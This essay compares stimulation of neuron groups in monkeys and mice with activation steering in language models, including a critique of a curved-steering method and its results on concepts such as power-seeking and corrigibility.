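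They then applied a 10-microamp current while the dots were on the screen, on a random half of trials. Earlier work suggested that this current would directly activate neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip. They used only sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path. They matched the dots to the position, axis of motion and speed that the cells preferred.

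Current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of these 30, it biased the monkey's choices towards the preferred direction of the stimulated cells. Newsome and colleagues expressed the size of each effect as the percentage of extra coherent dots that would have changed the choices as much, which was 7.7% in one example and 20.1% in another.

When coarse stimulation works, its effect is very predictable. But it had no significant effect at about half the sites, even in a brain area well suited to it. One possible reason is that the researchers could map preferred directions only along the electrode's path, so they did not know the preferred directions of cells 50 micrometres to either side.

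Further results suggest that the layout is responsible for the successes. In one case, where the preferred direction reversed abruptly, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, reports that raising the current to 80 microamps removed the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also removed the bias.

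The stronger current has an effect similar to that of a steering vector that is too strong, but the cause is probably different. A stronger current spreads to neighbouring columns with other preferences, so it changes both the direction and the size of the push, whereas increasing the strength of a steering vector changes only the size.

### Where current fails

Cicmil and Krug describe other experiments in which electrical current biased monkeys' judgements of depth, their direction of travel, and whether a picture showed a face. For faces, the bias was larger at sites whose cells were more selective for faces.

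They also describe sites where stimulation failed even though the cells seemed suitable. Stimulating depth-selective cells in MT biased coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine task. Some neurons in a nearby area respond to both visual and balance cues about the direction of heading. Stimulating that area biased judgements based on vision but not those based on balance, for which the cells were only weakly tuned.

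For stimulation to change behaviour, cells with the same preference have to be neighbours, and the rest of the brain has to use those cells for the task. Similarly, a language model can hold a concept in a form that a probe detects but that has little effect on the model's output.

A column can also carry more than one kind of information. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports on stimulation at 102 MT sites in three monkeys. The effect on judgements of direction depended on how strongly the cells at the site were also tuned for depth, although the monkeys did not have to judge depth.

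Electrical stimulation of the brain produces simple perceptions more reliably than complex ones. Stimulating the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, reliably makes people see small spots of light. Results from later visual areas are less consistent. In one study, stimulation at about two thirds of face-selective sites caused face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted the naming of familiar faces. In another, stimulating a face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that activity in these later areas is more spread out and more complex in time, so current at one point cannot imitate it.

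Language models don't show the same trend. Fan and colleagues had the least success steering surface formats, the least abstract concepts they tested. This is some evidence that a difference-of-means direction is not coarse in the way that electrical current is.

### Picking cells with light where they are mixed

In the visual cortex of mice, neurons that prefer edges at different angles are intermingled. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) describes the clustering by preferred angle as minimal, so activating a group of cells with the same preference requires very precise aim, whereas an electrode would activate cells with a mixture of preferences.

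Researchers can get this precision with optogenetics. They add a gene that makes neurons fire in response to light, and shape a laser beam into a hologram that hits dozens of chosen cells at once. They also add a protein that glows when a cell is active, so they can watch how the surrounding cells respond.

Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used this method to imitate the sight of stripes. They showed mice vertical and horizontal stripes, recorded which cells clearly preferred one or the other, and later activated each group with no stripes on the screen. For comparison, they activated equally large groups of randomly chosen cells.

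In four mice with no training on any task, the researchers stimulated groups of about 30 cells. They trained a classifier to distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes using only cells that were never stimulated and were not close to a target. They then applied it to trials in which they stimulated cells with light but showed no stripes. The classifier usually identified which group they had stimulated when the cells shared a preference, but with random cells it did no better than on trials without stimulation. Unlike the random cells, the cells with a shared preference apparently set off something like the natural response in the rest of the network.

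Seven other mice learned to lick for one pattern and not for the other. The researchers then replaced the patterns with light. Only one mouse could tell the two selected groups apart from the first session. The other six could do so by light alone after several sessions in which the researchers paired the light with very faint stripes. Five mice continued for several weeks and chose correctly on 89.5% of light-only trials, compared with 91.1% for real stripes.

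The mice had much more trouble with the random groups. Only one of six could tell them apart immediately after the paired sessions, and three of the seven eventually learned to. The difference was clearest when Marshel and colleagues switched to cells they had never stimulated before. Mice responded correctly to new groups with the right preferences, including one mouse for which the researchers had never paired the new groups with stripes. But they could not respond correctly to new random groups, even if they had learned the old ones.

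This is good evidence that the mice were responding to what the cells represent and not just to a familiar sensation. It is somewhat weaker evidence that random cells are ineffective, because in the trained mice the light activated a smaller share of the random cells than of the selected ones. The researchers found no such difference in the untrained mice.

Activating about 20 cells with the same preference was enough for the classifier's accuracy to level off at nearly 100%, and the behaviour of the mice followed a similar curve. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of two cells, but no mouse could distinguish single cells. Cells in a deep layer of the cortex had more effect than the same number of cells nearer the surface.

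So few cells are enough because the network amplifies the stimulation. As Marshel and colleagues activated more cells, a larger share of the other cells with the same preference also became active, while cells with the opposite preference became less likely to. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* (Baker and Gong, 2023) cites earlier work in which stimulating two neurons activated groups of tens of neurons.

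*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) reports that activating a few cells in the mouse visual cortex suppressed the rest of the population on average. When the targeted cells were ones that respond to a particular image, other cells that respond to that image became active before the suppression.

Researchers have also chosen which neurons to stimulate in a way that resembles choosing SAE features by their effect on the output. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* describes two approaches. In the first, researchers pick cells by their average activity during the relevant trials, and activating 10 to 30 of these at once was enough to recruit others. In the second, they estimate how cells influence each other and pick those most able to activate the whole group. Stimulating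 such cells improved the animals' performance on a learned task and could produce the learned behaviour without a stimulus.

### Patterns the brain already produces

Stimulation can put a group of neurons into a state it would never reach by itself. An experiment on learning, which involved no stimulation, suggests that such states may be hard for an animal to use. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues had two monkeys move a cursor to targets on a screen using only the activity of their motor cortex. They changed the decoder, the program that translated neural activity into cursor movement, to see whether the monkeys could adapt.

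The electrodes recorded 85 to 91 neural units, each of which was the activity picked up by one electrode. Connected neurons tend to become more or less active together, so the units do not vary independently. Each day, the researchers found the ten patterns of joint activity that best described how the units varied. The space of all combinations of these patterns is called the intrinsic manifold. Here it is a flat ten-dimensional slice of the full space of unit activity, though manifolds can also be curved.

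The decoder worked in two steps:

unit activity (about 90 numbers) → joint patterns (10 numbers) → cursor velocity (2 numbers)

The researchers made changes within the manifold by altering the second step. The monkeys could then regain control with the patterns they already produced, if they learned how each one now affected the cursor. The researchers made changes outside the manifold by altering the first step, so that good control required the units to vary together in new ways.

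Both kinds of change made the monkeys much worse at first. They largely regained control, often within hours, in 42 sessions with changes within the manifold, but improved little in 54 sessions with changes outside it. When the researchers restored the original decoder, performance briefly suffered after changes within the manifold but not after changes outside it, which also suggests that the monkeys had learned only the changes within it.

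Sadtler and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first, rotated the decoder by similar angles, and required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual units. For one monkey, they also made sure the range of possible solutions to search was equally large.

A push in a random direction would lie mostly outside such a manifold. With 90 units and a 10-dimensional manifold, only about a ninth of the push's squared length would be inside. If the brain responds best to its usual patterns, this is another reason to expect stimulating random groups of cells to work badly, though this manifold came from monkeys' motor cortex, not the visual cortex of mice.

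However, a pattern that is hard to learn to produce is not necessarily hard to respond to. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) simulated the experiment with an artificial network. The network learned both kinds of change equally well when it received perfect information about how each unit had contributed to the cursor's error. Changes outside the manifold became harder only when this information was noisy or incomplete, or when the network could alter only some of its connections. They also note that monkeys can learn changes outside the manifold with gradual training over several days.

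The main obstacle in this simulation was working out which units should change. Steering avoids this obstacle because the researcher computes the change and adds it directly. The manifold may also shift over time, according to recent evidence cited in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026).

Experiments on single neurons compare natural and artificial activity more directly. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) comments on a study in which Ribeiro and colleagues used light to make individual neurons fire in living animals. A decoder using the activity of the surrounding network could identify a neuron much more easily if light had made it fire than if it had fired as part of ongoing activity. The size of the resulting burst of network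 activity also grew with the number of initial spikes at a different rate in the two cases.

The same cell can therefore have different effects depending on whether its spike fits what the network is already doing. Farrell and Toyoizumi propose distinguishing "on-dynamics" perturbations, which fit the ongoing activity, from "off-dynamics" ones, which don't. A manifold describes which states are common but not the order in which activity moves through them, so a push could lead to a common state at an unusual moment. Farrell and Toyoizumi call the mechanism behind the different responses "still mysterious", and the single-spike results do not show whether off-dynamics pushes are better or worse at changing behaviour.

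### Testing the analogy with language models

The analogy between stimulating neurons and steering a language model is weakest on physical layout. A current activates whatever is near the electrode, so the arrangement of neurons limits which ones can be stimulated together. In a model, a researcher can add any vector to the activations, and the order of the coordinates doesn't make any two of them closer. A language model therefore has nothing like a column in MT, where a crude stimulus can be accurate because similar neurons sit together.

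A coarse push is also a poor analogy for a difference of means. Marshel and colleagues compared cells' average responses to vertical and horizontal stripes, and chose the cells with a strong preference. This is close to taking a difference of means, removing the small entries and making the large ones roughly equal. The random groups of cells resemble a random steering vector. The experiment therefore shows that choosing cells by a labelled comparison gives a much better push than choosing them at random. It does not compare labelled averages with anything like a learned dictionary, so if anything it is evidence for dense directions.

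SAE features also differ from brain cells. A feature is an estimate that can change when the dictionary is retrained, whereas a cell is a physical object that researchers can find again. Marshel and colleagues stimulated the same cells for weeks. A feature's decoder direction also alters nearly every coordinate of the activation, so the 64 neurons that Ernst and colleagues changed in each language model are a closer counterpart to a group of cells targeted with light.

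Animals can also learn during an experiment, while a language model's weights stay fixed during steering. The mice got rewards and punishments on light-only trials, and some learned to distinguish groups of random cells. According to Cicmil and Krug, monkeys with enough training can detect weak currents in every visual area that researchers have tested, although this can take thousands of trials. Because animals can learn to respond to an arbitrary signal, a trained response doesn't show that the signal resembles anything natural.

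The motion experiments with monkeys are better evidence in this respect. The monkeys earned rewards for reporting the true direction of the dots, even on trials with current, so they should have learned to resist the bias. The problem doesn't arise with the untrained mice either, since they had no task to learn.

The remaining analogy is mostly geometric. In both cases, a push works if enough of it goes towards what the experimenter cares about. Stimulation in MT meets this condition because of how the cells are laid out. In a language model, the experimenter has to find a suitable direction using well-chosen examples or a dictionary of sparse features. The brain experiments don't show how often averaging over text fails to separate a concept from others that tend to appear with it.

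The analogy suggests measuring how much of a difference of means relates to the concept before steering with it. One could decompose it into SAE features and have people judge which are related. If the hypothesis carries over, a sparse feature should have the greatest advantage over the difference of means when the related share is smallest, whether the concept is broad or narrow. Each feature should be weighted by its effect on the output as well as its length, because some unrelated features may have little effect.

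### Steering along curved activation patterns

The work on manifolds has a closer parallel in language models. If a model's activations lie near a curved surface, adding a long straight vector can move an activation off the surface and into a region where the later layers have had no training. Several research groups have tried to steer along the surface instead.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, do this by describing each activation with additional numbers. If an activation had only two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, one could add their squares and their product to the description. A straight line in this larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one. For real activations there would be far too many products to list, so the method compares pairs of activations *x* and *y* with a formula that has the same effect:

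*k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y* + *γ*)^*p*

Here *x* · *y* is the dot product, *γ* is a constant and *p* is 2 or 3. A technique called kernel principal component analysis then finds the main directions of variation in the larger space. Let φ(*h*) be an activation's position along those directions, and let φ⁻¹ be an approximate way back. The steering direction *u* is the difference between the average positions of examples with and without the behaviour, scaled to length one. The steered activation is

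*h*′ = *h* + [φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) + *αu*) − φ⁻¹(φ(*h*))]

Because the mapping back is imperfect, the second term in the brackets is subtracted to keep whatever φ fails to capture, just as clamping an SAE feature keeps the SAE's error. If φ were linear, the bracket would be the same for every activation, and this would be ordinary steering. When φ is nonlinear, both the size and the direction of the change depend on the current activation, whereas clamping a feature adapts only the size.

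Raval and colleagues compared this with an ordinary difference of means on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They built each direction from 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations. For the first four concepts in the table, the figures are the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question. For the other four, they are the rise in a trait score out of 100 that a language model gave to open-ended replies.

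| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

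Curved steering did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions. On open-ended replies, which are closer to what people usually want from steering, the straight vector did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one.

The largest gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. On Phi, the straight vector changed the two-choice answers by less than 3 points for every concept, yet raised every open-ended score by at least 61. A strength of 5 also means different things for the two methods, because one measures it in activation space and the other in the larger space, so a range of strengths that suits one could easily be too weak for the other.

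The evidence that activation space is curved is also weaker than it looks. Raval and colleagues trained small networks to compress activations into a few numbers and then rebuild them. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But the path is measured in the space of rebuilt activations, while the straight line is measured in the compressed space. If the rebuilding step doubled every number, the surface would be flat and the ratio would be 2. Their method also lengthens paths through regions where the networks disagree, so a high ratio can reflect uncertainty as well as curvature.

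In a test on artificial data with controlled curvature, the two methods did about equally well on gently curved surfaces, but the straight vector failed badly on sharply curved ones. This supports the basic reasoning. However, the sharper curvature came from shrinking the sphere on which the data lay, so a push of the same strength also went further relative to the sphere's size.

Their most useful result for explaining why concepts differ is about where curved steering helps. For each concept, they measured whether curved steering pushed harder on activations that were further from their counterparts with the desired behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three behaviours on which curved steering clearly won on Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, on which curved steering lost, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four open-ended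 traits. They suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method. The check fits the Llama results well, but corrigibility was by far the biggest success for curved steering on Phi, so the check would have to be repeated for each model.

They also grouped the activations without the desired behaviour into clusters and computed a separate difference of means for each. These local vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall one. This is partly expected, because each cluster has peculiarities that its counterparts with the behaviour only partly share, and the difference includes them. But the result also agrees with the finding by Robertson and colleagues that some concepts' directions rotate between contexts, so no fixed vector, dense or sparse, can match them in every context.

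Curved steering still starts from averages over labelled examples and uses no dictionary. Raval and colleagues did not test SAE features, and their larger model has under 4 billion parameters. If their gains hold up against a better-tuned baseline, some concepts that a difference of means steers poorly may need a push that changes with the context rather than a sparser one.
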